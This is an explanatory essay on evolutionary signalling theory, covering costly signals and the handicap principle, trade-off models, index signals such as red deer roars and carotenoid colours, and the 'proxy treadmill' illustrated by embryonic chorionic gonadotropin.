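In 1993, Grafen and the biologist Rufus Johnstone showed formally that some signallers can be dishonest without destroying the signal, provided that signallers use several different strategies at equilibrium. They argued that a stable signal has to be honest only on average, and concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur in nature. This is a considerable retreat from the 1990 result, in which females judge every male correctly.

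Some harmless insects have the warning colours of wasps. Grafen argued in 1990 that bright colours are risky because some predators are not put off by them. Most edible species therefore lose more than they gain by being conspicuous, but a few do not. The warning works because brightness happens, on the whole, to be less harmful to nasty species. Nothing guarantees this correlation, and if it ran the other way, warning colours would not evolve and biologists would never see them.

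Bluffing in fights works a little differently, because the cost of a threat depends on how the rival responds. It is almost nothing if the rival flees and large if he attacks. An animal with reason to think its rival will back down can therefore make a dangerous-looking threat at little cost. Grafen expected occasional bluffs of this kind, as long as threats were honest often enough for rivals to keep believing them.

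How often a signal must be true to be worth heeding depends on what the receiver stands to lose. A bird that ignores a real alarm call may die, while a bird that flees from a false one loses a few seconds of feeding, so a bird can do better by heeding alarms even when most of them are false.

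## Does an honest signal have to cost anything?

In the earlier two-type example, the reward for signalling was 10, and the signal cost a good signaller 3 and a poor one 12. The poor type doesn't signal because its cost exceeds the reward, and the good type's cost doesn't affect that decision. The signal would work just as well if it cost the good type nothing, or if the good type gained 1 from signalling even when nobody responded.

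| Cost to good type | Cost to poor type | Good type's net gain | Poor type's net gain | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | −2 | Only the good type |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Only the good type |
| −1 | 12 | 11 | −2 | Only the good type |

But a signal can be free to those who send it honestly only if it would be expensive for the rest.

A signal can be honest even if it costs every signaller the same, as long as some gain more from a response than others. Suppose a signal costs both types 5, and a response is worth 10 to one type and 3 to the other. Only the first type will signal. A nestling's begging may work like this, since food is worth more to a hungry chick than to a full one, even if calling costs them the same.

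Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, trace the result that an honest signal need not cost anything to papers by Hurd in 1995 and Számadó in 1999, on games with only a few possible signals and responses. In their everyday example, telling one's parents about a good mark at school costs nothing and is even pleasant, yet parents can still believe it because a child who had invented the mark would stand to gain less or lose more than an honest one. In 2001 Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom extended the argument to Grafen's model, in which tails can have any length. By choosing a different cost function, they could bring the cost to honest males as close to zero as they liked.

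### The slope is fixed and the level is free

These were particular examples. In 2023 Számadó and colleagues worked out a formula for all the trade-offs that can keep a signaller honest. Their signaller, of hidden quality *q*, requests an amount *z* of something that the receiver controls, such as food or matings. Louder begging, for instance, is a request for more food. The receiver does best by giving a signaller of that quality the amount *ẑ*. The signaller would like more, because its benefit, *B*(*z*), is still rising at *ẑ*. The signaller will request *ẑ* only if something else makes larger requests unattractive. Számadó and colleagues call this the trade-off function, *T*, and in the simplest case the signaller's fitness is *B* + *T*. Near *ẑ*, the function must have the form

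*T*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*) × (*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*) × (*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The second term sets the slope of the trade-off. *B*′(*ẑ*) is what the signaller would gain from requesting slightly more, and the trade-off must take away exactly that much. Otherwise the signaller would do better by requesting slightly more or less. The third term sets the trade-off's curvature. *B*″(*ẑ*) measures how the slope of the benefit changes, and *ε* is any positive number. This term makes *ẑ* a local fitness peak, so small departures in either direction reduce fitness. Honesty does not restrict the remaining terms, shown as dots.

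The first term, *D*(*q*), is the value of the trade-off when the signaller is honest. Honesty doesn't restrict *D* either. It can be negative, so that the honest signaller bears a cost, zero, so that the signal is free, or positive, so that the signaller benefits from the signal regardless of the response.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the benefit is *B* = 12*z* − *z*² and the receiver does best by giving 2. Without a trade-off, the signaller would request 6. At *z* = 2, the benefit has a slope of 8 and a second derivative of −2. With *ε* = 1, the third term disappears, leaving *T* = *D* − 8(*z* − 2).

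| Amount requested | Benefit | Fitness if *D* = −3 | Fitness if *D* = 0 | Fitness if *D* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 2 (honest) | 20 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 27 | 16 | 19 | 22 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The honest request is best in every column, and asking for one unit more or less lowers the signaller's payoff by 1. *D* works like a fixed fee or bonus. The signaller cannot change it by changing the request, so it gives no reason to be honest or dishonest.

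In most biological models the two parts multiply, because a male who dies before breeding gets no benefit from his attractiveness. The level and slope are then no longer independent, because the slope of *T* has to be −*B*′*D*/*B*, so halving *D* also halves the slope. Számadó and colleagues found that free and beneficial honest signals exist in these models too.

Grafen reached a different answer because he also assumed that a stronger signal always costs more and that the worst signallers send no signal and bear no cost. Every other signaller then sends a signal that costs something, though the cost may be tiny. In the example, it could stay close to zero for requests up to almost 2 and then climb steeply. Számadó and colleagues accept that Grafen's assumptions may be realistic for some signals, but object to treating what follows from them as a general law. Whether a real signal is costly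 therefore depends on where its cost begins to climb, which the conditions for honesty don't determine.

The formula describes only what happens close to the honest request, so a small lie cannot benefit the signaller, but a very large one might if the remaining terms allow it. It also doesn't determine how strong the signal is for each quality. In a well-known model of begging by the biologist Charles Godfray, signal strength rises and then falls as the chick's condition changes, so two chicks in different condition could beg equally hard. Godfray left out half the range of conditions to avoid this.

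### An experiment with students

The general solution implies that people should signal honestly even when honest signallers are paid to do so. Számadó, Samu and Takács tested this with 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer randomly made some players signallers and the others receivers, and made half of the signallers "good" and half "poor". Only the signaller knew their own type. The signaller chose one of two neutral symbols to show the receiver, who then decided whether to hand over a resource. A signaller who got the resource won 1,200 forints. The receiver won the same amount for giving it to a good signaller or refusing a poor one. Afterwards the receiver learned the signaller's type. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each group of students played three of the game's nine versions.

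In three versions, one symbol cost a poor player 1,500 forints more than the other but cost a good player only 200 more. The more expensive symbol is the "strong" signal in the table, where a minus sign means the experimenters paid the player.

| Version | Good player, weak signal | Good player, strong signal | Poor player, weak signal | Poor player, strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal pays good players | −300 | −100 | 0 | 1,500 |
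| Strong signal is free to good players | −200 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Strong signal costs good players | −100 | 100 | 0 | 1,500 |

A poor player who sends the strong signal loses money even if the receiver believes it, because 1,500 is more than the prize. In three other versions, the strong signal cost both types 1,500 more than the weak one. In the last three, the two signals cost a player the same.

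The researchers measured how often signals matched the signaller's type (honesty), how often receivers acted on the signal (trust) and how often receivers made the right decision (accuracy). Guessing would give about 50% on each.

| Versions | Honesty | Trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between the symbols | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Strong signal 1,500 dearer for both types | 56% | 51% | 52% |
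| Strong signal much dearer for poor players | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Strong signal pays good players | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| Strong signal is free to good players | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| Strong signal costs good players | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The first three rows differ far more than chance would explain. The last three, which average over the different trade-offs, do not differ significantly on any measure. Receivers did better than guessing only when the strong signal cost poor players much more than good players. Even then, only about 65% of good players sent the strong signal in the last rounds, while over 90% of poor players sent the weak one. Receivers gave the resource after 80% of strong signals but also after 36% of weak ones.

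Good players also tended to send the strong signal when it cost everyone 1,500, although they could only lose by sending it. Each student played every role in turn, so each stood to gain if the group's signals were informative. The researchers suggest this as one reason for the good players' behaviour, along with a general human tendency to tell the truth.

The experiment is good evidence that honest signallers need not lose money overall, but it is a weaker test of whether costs matter at all. The good player's cost varied only between −100 and 100, which is small compared with the prize of 1,200. One version that the researchers counted as favouring the handicap principle charged good players 100 for either symbol, and Grafen would not have expected such a charge to make anyone honest. Good players in the successful versions also always gave up 200 forints by choosing the strong signal,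 even when they came out ahead.

### When rivals make bluffers pay

Other animals can also impose the cost of bluffing. The paper wasp *Polistes dominula* has black facial marks that vary between individuals. In 2004 the biologists Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported that the pattern predicted a wasp's size and dominance, although the marks seem to cost very little to grow. They painted wasps' faces, changing the pattern on some but not others, and staged contests between pairs of strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive towards losers whose pattern had been changed than towards the other losers.

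In a later study, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) attributed the punishment to a mismatch between a wasp's face and her behaviour. A weak wasp with a strong wasp's face invites a test that she fails, while a strong wasp with the same face has little to fear from a test. The penalty therefore falls mainly on bluffers, much as in the first table of this section. However, Cervo and colleagues (2008) studied the same species in Italy and did not find that the marks worked as a badge of status there.

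Penn and Számadó point out that punishment is not a handicap, although many biologists have treated it as one. A handicap is supposed to burden the honest signaller, but a strong wasp's facial markings burden her very little. The threat of attack deters weak wasps from faking them.

### Replacing handicaps with trade-offs

Penn and Számadó argue from results like these that the handicap principle should be given what the ecologist Thomas Getty called an "honorable retirement". In their view, the cost that honest signallers actually bear is not necessary for honesty, since signals without a cost can be honest. It is also not sufficient, since a signal that costs everyone the same does not distinguish one signaller from another.

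Some critics of the handicap principle object to measuring a signal's cost in energy rather than fitness, since the energy a bird uses to grow a tail increases its fitness if the tail brings enough extra offspring. They also find no clear case in which a signal is honest because it is costly, though many signals are both honest and costly. Studies of the peacock's train, the principle's most famous example, found that it did not hamper the birds' movement.

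Some of the evidence that Számadó and colleagues cite against the handicap principle in *A general signalling theory* is weaker than they suggest. In a classic experiment, Andersson changed the length of male widowbirds' tails and found that females preferred very long ones. Számadó and colleagues say this directly contradicts the principle, but Zahavi also expected females to prefer long tails, and his claim was about how the tails affected survival. Studies that compare different males can also mislead, because a well-fed male can grow a longer tail and still outlive a hungry male with a short one. Számadó and colleagues themselves use this effect to explain why expected trade-offs sometimes don't appear.

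Signalling trade-off theory is a proposed replacement for the handicap principle. It defines a cost as a property of one quantity and a trade-off as a relation between two, in which raising one lowers the other. In Grafen's example, survival and mating success both add to a male's fitness. A longer tail increases his mating success and lowers his chance of survival, with no separate cost to subtract. Signals are honest when this trade-off is more favourable for animals in good condition, so that their optimal signal is stronger than that of animals in poor condition. Punishment fits the same description, since a weak animal that bluffs to get food or mates runs a greater risk of injury than a strong animal giving the same signal.

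The theory is also meant to explain deception, which its proponents think earlier theory neglected. If edible and toxic butterflies face the same trade-off when they grow a wing pattern, both can grow it. An animal close to death has little future to lose, so it may do best by putting everything into courtship. Parasitised male fruit flies do court more, and food-deprived male sticklebacks become brighter. In *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, co-author István Zachar suggests asking what it would cost a person to fake a signal, "in terms of what else they could have done".

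The theory gives field researchers a useful reason to measure how both the benefits and the losses change when an animal signals a little more. It is less clear how anyone could refute it. It predicts that every honest communication system will involve condition-dependent trade-offs, but these may be in the animal's physiology, social life or whole life history, and may be hard to see. A biologist who fails to find one can always suppose that it lies elsewhere. Grafen's condition already weighed a male's losses against his gains. To that extent the theory renames his result, though the old name did lead people to look for waste.

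### Costs without waste

Grafen and his colleagues still describe signals in terms of costs. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen start from traits that were useful before other animals paid attention to them. Suppose that tails help birds steer, and that the best length for steering is 10 centimetres for a weak bird and 12 for a strong one. Tail length is then a cue to strength, which females can begin to use at no cost to the males. Once females respond, each male gains by growing a tail slightly longer than is best for steering. The first extra millimetres cost him almost nothing, because fitness changes very little close to the best length.

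Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen predict honest signals whenever quality is correlated with a trait's usefulness apart from the information it carries. Their model therefore places free cues and costly handicaps on a continuum. Számadó and colleagues accept the continuum but argue that it should extend to signals that benefit the signaller in their own right. The disagreement is also partly about words. In an earlier paper, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry treated the potential cost of faking, including penalties that other animals impose, as the essence of costly signalling theory. If "costly signalling" means that, free honest signals don't contradict the theory.

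In *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, Fromhage and Henshaw (2022) treat honest signals as costly but not wasteful. The general solution describes every trade-off that would keep signals honest, but gives no reason to expect such trade-offs in nature. Fromhage and Henshaw think we should expect them because of the way survival and mating success multiply.

In their model a male's quality is the size of his budget of resources, which he divides between a signal that brings matings and his own survival. Suppose each unit buys one unit of mating success or one unit of survival, and fitness is the product of the two. A male with 20 units does best by spending 10 on each, for a fitness of 10 × 10 = 100. A male with 12 units does best by spending 6 on each, for a fitness of 36. If he copies the richer male's signal, he has only 2 units left for survival, and his fitness falls to 10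 × 2 = 20. The signal takes 10 units from either male, but that is half of the richer male's budget and five sixths of the poorer male's, and the poorer male wastes resources only if he bluffs.

Multiplication matters because a male gains most by adding to whichever part he has neglected. Fromhage and Henshaw give an example in which the returns from signalling diminish and survival rises in proportion to investment. If fitness is the sum of the two, every male with enough resources spends 0.36 units on his signal and puts the rest into survival, so females learn nothing from the signal. If fitness is the product, a male with 1 unit spends 0.43 on the signal and a male with 2 units spends 0.69.

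Honesty can fail in the model if investment in survival brings increasing returns, because the richest males may then do best by investing so much in survival that they signal less than poorer ones. Fromhage and Henshaw think increasing returns are unlikely for the chance of surviving to breed, which cannot exceed 1 and probably gets harder to improve as it approaches that limit. They are less sure about how long an adult goes on breeding, which has no such limit, and would like researchers to measure it.

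Fromhage and Henshaw's model is simplified too, in that males divide their budget only once, so it doesn't cover the dying fly that courts harder, and females' preferences do not evolve. The model doesn't show that sexual signals are good for a population. Trees compete for light by growing tall, and a forest of shorter trees might do as well with less wood. But each tall tree uses its resources well given what its neighbours do, and they think the same is true of the peacock.

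### Partly honest signals

So far, signalling has cost low-quality signallers enough to deter them from bluffing. When the cost is too low to do that, full honesty is impossible, but signals can still be informative. In 2013 Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger described a hybrid equilibrium, in which signals stay partly honest without large costs. Some low-quality signallers bluff, and receivers respond only some of the time.

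In the first section's example, choosiness stopped benefiting females once a third of feeble males had long tails, and nothing kept that share from rising further. Suppose growing a long tail leaves a feeble male with half a chick fewer on average, and a vigorous male with a tenth of a chick fewer. If every female is choosy, the tail brings two extra chicks, so feeble males gain by growing one. If only a quarter of females are choosy, it brings roughly half an extra chick, and feeble males just break even.

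The population is then at an equilibrium if a third of feeble males have long tails and a quarter of females are choosy. A choosy female can expect three chicks, the same as a female who mates at random, because the feeble males with long tails cancel the advantage of being choosy. A feeble male does equally well with a long or a short tail. Three quarters of long-tailed males are vigorous, compared with half of all males, so the tail still carries information. A long tail gains a vigorous male half a chick and loses him a tenth of a chick.

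Számadó, Samu and Takács report that Rubin and colleagues had people play a game of this kind in a laboratory in 2020 and found that partly informative communication developed. But the comparison group had no conflict of interest, so the experiment could not show whether costs or trade-offs had kept the signals informative.

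## What makes a signal physically hard to fake?

In the examples so far, a feeble male could send a vigorous male's signal, but doing so would usually hurt him more than it helped. Some signals may be reliable for the simpler reason that a feeble male cannot produce them. In *Animal Signals* (2003), Maynard Smith and Harper called such a signal an index, which they defined as a signal that animals cannot fake and whose intensity depends causally on the quality it shows. McCoy and Haig, in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), describe index signals as tied to "uncheatable physical processes".

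The height of a scent mark can indicate an animal's size, but animals can exaggerate it. Many male mammals mark places with urine, and a small animal cannot reach as high as a large one in the same posture. Dwarf mongooses spend longer investigating higher marks. But undersized males leave marks higher than their size would predict, and mongooses typically do a handstand to mark. Small dogs similarly raise their legs at a steeper angle than large dogs. McCoy and Haig suggest that once every male mongoose did handstands, the height of a mark would again show body size, because a large mongoose on its front paws still reaches higher than a small one. The red deer stag's roar seems to have a similar history, and biologists have studied it in far more detail.

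### How a stag's size affects his roar

A roar begins in the larynx, where air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate. The rate of vibration sets the pitch. The sound then passes through the vocal tract (the throat and mouth). The air there resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, and strengthens the parts of the sound near them. Resonance is also much of the reason a cello and a violin sound different when they play the same note.

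*Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* (Fitch, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that separates pitch from formants. When an animal breathes a mixture of helium and oxygen, in which sound travels faster than in air, its formants rise. Its pitch stays the same because its vocal folds still vibrate at the same rate. Researchers have found this in songbirds, frogs, alligators and monkeys.

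The simplest model of a vocal tract is a uniform tube, closed at the larynx and open at the mouth. If the tube has length *L* and sound travels through it at speed *c*, the formants lie at

*c*/4*L*, 3*c*/4*L*, 5*c*/4*L*, …

and the gap between neighbouring formants is *c*/2*L*. In warm, humid air *c* is about 350 metres per second, so a tube 50 centimetres long has formants at 175, 525 and 875 hertz, with gaps of 350. Lengthening the tube by 10% lowers them all by about 9%. A real vocal tract varies in width, which shifts individual formants, but the average gap still depends mainly on its length.

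Vocal tracts grow roughly in proportion to the rest of the body, so a larger animal has lower, more closely spaced formants. Pitch is a much poorer guide to size. Among people of the same age and sex, formant spacing explains several times as much of the variation in height as pitch does. Reby and McComb, in *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* (2003), found a similar contrast in a large collection of roars from free-ranging red deer. Young stags had higher voices than adults, but among adults the heavier stags did not have a lower pitch. Heavier and older stags did reach lower formants, and stags with lower formants had greater reproductive success.

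### Stretching the vocal tract

Red deer stags produce these lowest formants by lowering the larynx, which sits high in the throat in most mammals. Fitch and Reby (2001), in *The descended larynx is not uniquely human*, found that a stag's larynx rests about as low as a human's, and that he pulls it down further when he roars, as far as his breastbone. Acoustics Today (2011) puts the movement at more than 30 centimetres. Fitch and Reby suggested that this lengthens the vocal tract and makes the stag sound larger than he is.

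An example with invented lengths shows what happens when the trick spreads.

| | Vocal tract, larynx at rest | Formant gap | Vocal tract, larynx lowered | Formant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stag | 50 cm | 350 Hz | 75 cm | 233 Hz |
| Large stag | 56 cm | 313 Hz | 84 cm | 208 Hz |

If only the small stag lowers his larynx, his gap of 233 hertz makes him sound much larger than the large stag, whose gap is 313. The large stag then does better by lowering his own. Once both do it, the large stag has the smaller gap again, and the ratio between the two gaps is the same as before. All stags now sound bigger, but a listener can still rank them by size as well as it could at the start.

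Listeners can judge a stag's size from his roar only because larger stags can stretch their vocal tracts further. If small stags could also stretch theirs to 84 centimetres, listeners could not judge size this way. Reby and McComb think the breastbone prevents this, because the larynx cannot move past it and the distance to it depends on the stag's size. A stag can still sound smaller than he is by not stretching fully, so a listener learns most from the lowest formants the stag ever reaches. The same seems to hold for fallow deer. According to *Intrasexual selection drives sensitivity to pitch, formants and duration*, fallow bucks lengthen their vocal tracts by an average of 52% when they groan, yet their lowest formants are still an accurate guide to body size.

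### Do deer use the information?

A correlation between formants and weight does not show that deer pay attention to formants, so Reby, McComb and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Red deer stags use formants as assessment cues during intrasexual agonistic interactions*. They altered the formants of roars to simulate callers of different sizes and played them to stags. Stags paid more attention, roared back more often and stretched their own vocal tracts further when a roar suggested a larger rival. In an experiment by Ben Charlton that the University of Sussex (2007) announced, ovulating hinds heard roars that differed only in their formants from two loudspeakers, and they also responded to apparent size, preferring the roars that suggested a larger male.

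Stags might react like this to any change in a roar. Garcia, Charlton and colleagues tested this in *Do Red Deer Stags (Cervus elaphus) Use Roar Fundamental Frequency (F0) to Assess Rivals?* (2013), with a similar experiment in Richmond Park, London, that changed only the pitch. They played each of eight stags roars at 70, 100, 130 and 160 hertz, which covers the natural range, from a loudspeaker 40 to 70 metres away. The stags looked towards the speaker in all 32 trials, roared back in 30 and walked towards it in 16, but pitch had no significant effect on how quickly or strongly they responded. With eight stags the experiment could have missed a small effect, though it rules out a large one. Stags seem to respond to the feature of a roar that indicates a rival's weight and to ignore pitch, which does not.

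Charlton and Reby (2016), in *The evolution of acoustic size exaggeration in terrestrial mammals*, looked for the same pattern in formant measurements from males of 35 species. Among species with no known means of lowering their formants, body mass accounted for 79% of the variation in formant spacing. Species that do have such means, including lowered larynges, extra resonating chambers and enlarged noses, had lower formants for their weight, but body mass still accounted for 58% of the variation among them. Males also had lower formants than their weight predicted in species where they are much larger than females, which is where sounding large should benefit them most.

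Charlton and Reby infer from the second line that the exaggerating species have reached limits of their own, such as the breastbone. That is plausible, but they did not measure the limits, and a comparison between species cannot show how well a hind can rank two stags. The same data also show that anatomical limits change as species evolve, so a limit that holds for all living stags may not hold for their descendants. Evolution has lengthened the vocal tract in several ways, and more than sixty bird species have elongated windpipes that probably serve the same purpose.

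### Red feathers and the chemistry behind them

The second standard example of an index is the red colour of many birds. It comes from carotenoids, yellow, orange and red pigments that birds cannot make and must get from food. Many species eat yellow carotenoids and convert some of them into red ones. McCoy and Haig report that biologists consider the resulting redness an honest index of metabolic function. The conversion is thought to depend on the basic processes cells use to obtain energy. If so, a bird whose cells work badly would grow duller feathers however much it ate, and the signal would stay honest without rivals or predators punishing bluffers.

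The evidence that colour tracks condition is mixed. In 2018 Weaver and colleagues pooled published studies of carotenoid colours in birds' feathers, comparing species that convert their dietary pigments with species that use them unchanged. Colour was related to some measures of quality but not others, and the relationships came from the species that convert their pigments.

The index hypothesis predicts this, but a cost could produce the same result. Conversion might use up something a sick bird needs to fight infection, so that the bird could turn red but would do better not to. In an essay published the year before, Weaver, Koch and Hill accepted that costly signalling and the index hypothesis are hard to separate in practice, and that both could be true of one ornament. Much of the evidence researchers had gathered for costs could be read as evidence for an index.

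Even a perfect link between metabolism and a pigment would not make colour honest, because females see only the colour, and other pigments can contribute to it. Male guppies colour their orange spots with carotenoids and also with drosopterins, which are red pigments they make themselves. The more drosopterins contribute to the colour, the less it depends on the supply of carotenoids.

Birds can also evolve feather structures that change how a pigment looks. McCoy and Haig imagine a population in which some males evolve a structure that makes the same pigment look 25% redder. If females accept any male with a redness of 100 or more, a male with this structure needs only enough pigment for a redness of 80. If the structure spreads to every male and females raise their standard to 125, they accept the same males as before. In the meantime, a female who judges by colour alone cannot tell a male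 with the better structure from a male in good condition.

McCoy and Haig offered this as a thought experiment and predicted that carotenoid colours would often have such enhancers. In 2021, McCoy and other colleagues reported a likely case in a genus of tanagers from Central and South America. The males look more intensely coloured than the females although their pigments are similar, and the shape of the males' feathers accounts for much of the difference. The study compared males with females, so it does not show that males in poor condition use feather shape to pass as healthy ones.

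Feather colour seems a weaker example of a hard-to-fake signal than the stag's roar. A stag can lower his larynx only as far as his breastbone, but biologists know of no similar limit on how far a bird can improve the optics of its feathers.

### Is a physical limit only a very high cost?

One commentator on John and colleagues' article noted that the term "index" covers two explanations of why a signal stays at its level. In the first, animals could raise the signal but never benefit overall from doing so, because the marginal cost is high and evolution does not reduce it. This is a costly signalling model, much like Grafen's. In the second, the signal's level cannot change at all, whatever an animal would gain by changing it, so no cost is needed to explain why it stays honest.

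To decide between them, a researcher would have to test whether the cost of producing the signal is what limits it. For a stag, the researcher could compare his lowest formants when he is rested with those late in the breeding season, when he is exhausted. If the effort of pulling down the larynx sets the limit, the tired stag should pull it down less far, and his lowest formants should be higher. If the breastbone sets the limit, his lowest formants should stay the same as long as he still pulls the larynx all the way down.

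That comparison would only settle what limits a living stag. Selection could still favour stags with longer necks, unless no such variation exists or longer necks harm the stags in some other way. Mammals and birds have lengthened their vocal tracts in many ways, so it is hard to believe that the signal can never change. Over long periods, a cost may well help keep an index honest, even if no individual ever bears it.

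Biologists commonly distinguish costly signals, which are too costly to fake, from indices, which are impossible to fake. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry (2014), in *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, argue that costs can explain why some indices exist. They added a mechanism of signal growth to a costly signalling model and found that selection can favour a growth mechanism that ties the signal to quality, because animals with it avoid the cost of a dishonest signal.

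The earlier tail example shows how this could happen. A long tail brought any male two extra chicks, but growing it meant 0.1 fewer chicks for a vigorous male and three fewer for a feeble one. Suppose a male's condition depends on luck, so that any gene is in a vigorous male half the time and in a feeble male the other half.

| What the gene does | Gain in a vigorous male | Gain in a feeble male | Average |
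|---|---|---|---|
| Never grows a long tail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always grows a long tail | 1.9 | −1 | 0.45 |
| Grows a long tail only if the body is vigorous | 1.9 | 0 | 0.95 |

The third gene spreads. After enough generations, every male's tail growth depends on his condition. A biologist who studied how tails grow would find that feeble males cannot grow long ones and would be right to call the tail an index, but it became one because long tails used to be bad for feeble males.

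Biernaskie and colleagues therefore treat costly signalling as an explanation of why honesty evolved, and an index as one mechanism by which animals achieve it. They think this mechanism could be very common.

Some indices may be less secure than they look. If predators become rare, for example, a long tail might lose a feeble male only one chick instead of three. A gene that always grows a long tail would then gain 1.45 chicks on average, against 0.95 for a gene that makes tail length depend on the male's condition. Any mutation that breaks this link would spread, and the tail would stop being an index. A stag's roar does not depend on such a penalty. Mutations can change the length of his vocal tract, but they cannot change the physical relation between its length and its resonances.

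Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman made a more radical objection in 2015, arguing that the sharp division between indices and signals that animals can fake is an artefact of the models. Modellers usually assume that a poor signaller can either always send the good signal, in which case only a cost can deter it, or never send it. Real signals can be anywhere in between. In their view, cost is only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

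The peahen example from the first section shows that a signal can stay honest even if it costs nothing and some males fake it. Half the males were vigorous, and choosing a long-tailed male was worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of feeble males had long tails. Suppose that long tails cost nothing, so every feeble male tries to grow one, but only one in five succeeds. About 83% of long-tailed males are then vigorous, and a choosy female can expect 3.17 chicks instead of 3.

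Difficulty and cost can together deter a bluffer when neither would alone. For example, a long tail might bring a male two extra chicks, while trying to grow one loses a feeble male half a chick. If he always succeeds, he gains 1.5 chicks by trying. If he succeeds one time in five, trying brings him only 0.4 extra chicks on average, less than the half chick he loses, so he does better not to try.

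## Why do signals that were once honest inflate?

In the models so far, the penalties and obstacles that deter a bluffer never change. A feeble male with a long tail always loses three chicks, or a feeble male always has a four-in-five chance of failing to grow a long tail. Real males vary, and a male who can produce the same signal more easily will leave more offspring. McCoy and Haig argue that signals therefore keep becoming less reliable guides to quality, and that choosers keep having to toughen or supplement them. They call this the proxy treadmill.

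### How a test wears out

Inflation starts with a trait that indicates quality, such as red feathers on a healthy bird. Females who prefer red males have healthier chicks, so the preference spreads and redder males win more matings. Then some males evolve a trick, such as a feather structure that makes their pigment look redder. Males in poor condition gain most from it, because females were already choosing the healthy ones, and healthy males who lack it lose their advantage.

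Females can respond by demanding more red, as in the earlier example, or by adding a test that the trick doesn't help with, such as the vigour of a male's dance. Either response then favours males with a new trick. John and colleagues describe the result as instability, escalation and elaboration. In education, for example, test scores rise (escalation) and universities start to ask about extracurricular activities too (elaboration).

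Females who add the dance test may go on caring about redness, because a female who stops risks having dull sons whom other females will reject. McCoy and Haig call a preference that survives for this reason "aesthetic residue". They compare it with Princeton's attempt to stop grade inflation. Princeton began holding grades down in 2004, but no comparable university followed. Critics said that low grades could hurt its students in the job market, and some applicants chose to study elsewhere. Princeton gave up the policy in 2014.

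Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the penalty for birds. Suppose that 95 of every 100 males are red and that 90 of every 100 females accept only red mates. A red male then has 1.05 mates on average and a dull one 0.1. But a female who ignores colour will still usually end up with a red mate. If sons take after their fathers, hers will have about 5% fewer mates than a choosy female's sons, and her daughters will lose nothing. She does better without the preference if looking for a red mate would reduce her number of chicks by more than about 2%. A worthless test should therefore last longest where it takes little effort to apply.

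John and colleagues mention other reasons why such tests might persist. Selection on the choosers may be weak, or better information may not be worth getting.

### Do attractive sons make the tail a good proxy?

The penalty for having dull sons comes from Fisher's runaway process, which John and colleagues treat as a special case of the treadmill. Nonacs, a biologist who commented on their article, objected that runaway selection is not a failure. In his view, a peahen's real goal is to have more grandchildren than other peahens. Even a healthy son will find few mates or none if his tail is dull, while a son with a splendid tail will give her many grandchildren, so the tail is an accurate guide to her goal.

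In their reply, John and colleagues agreed that a beautiful signal need not indicate anything except beauty. They said proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent are being considered, and that no single goal is the correct one. But they still thought it was worth asking whether a tail reflects some underlying value or only other females' taste. They imagined a second population of peafowl on another island, where a predator catches any male with a longer tail than average. Runaway selection never starts there, so the birds waste less energy on tails and, if all else is equal, have higher average fitness.

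Nonacs seems right about what selection rewards in an individual peahen. His argument also fits the treadmill better than he suggests, because McCoy and Haig use the success of attractive sons to explain why females keep preferring a signal that is no longer honest. The island example shows that this can harm a population, although John and colleagues accept that it is contentious for biologists to treat the good of the population as a goal.

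Nonacs raised a similar objection to the example of marsupial newborns racing for a teat. A newborn gains nothing from winning if its overgrown forearms then kill it before it can breed, so selection should favour the forearm size that also suits its mother. John and colleagues answered that strong forearms may still have limited how marsupials could evolve, since there are no marsupial whales or bats. That may be true, but it is a loss to the whole group over millions of years and doesn't show that any mother chose badly.

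### The hormone test in pregnancy

McCoy and Haig's main evidence comes from pregnancy, where the mother's body is the chooser and embryos are the candidates. Mothers do better to end a pregnancy early if the embryo is unlikely to thrive, and save their resources for another. The embryo's interests differ because it has no other chance to live. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception.

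For the first weeks, an embryo's survival depends on the corpus luteum, a temporary gland that forms in the mother's ovary at ovulation and makes progesterone, the hormone that maintains the lining of the womb. The placenta doesn't make enough progesterone to replace the gland until about the seventh week. At first, luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary, at the base of the brain, keeps the corpus luteum working. But the amount of LH it needs rises quickly. About two weeks after ovulation the supply is no longer enough, and the mother menstruates, losing any embryo that has not intervened.

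Embryos intervene by making their own hormone, chorionic gonadotropin (CG), which acts on the corpus luteum as LH does and keeps progesterone production going. CG evolved separately in horses and in the group that includes monkeys, apes and humans. McCoy and Haig conjecture that it began as a forgery. An embryo with CG could pass whatever test the mother's body had been applying.

On this account, mothers then began using the forged signal to test embryos. To make CG, an embryo has to build a protein and attach sugars to it, so the amount it makes shows whether its cells can do these basic jobs. Mothers whose corpus luteum needed more hormone would have kept the embryos that could make plenty of CG, which were healthier. The steep rise in the LH requirement fits this explanation, since biologists do not see it in mammals whose embryos make no CG.

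Embryos also evolved ways to raise their CG level that had nothing to do with health. Humans have six copies of the gene for the part of the molecule that distinguishes CG from LH, and rhesus macaques have three. When extra copies were still rare, an embryo with them could make more hormone than an equally healthy embryo without them.

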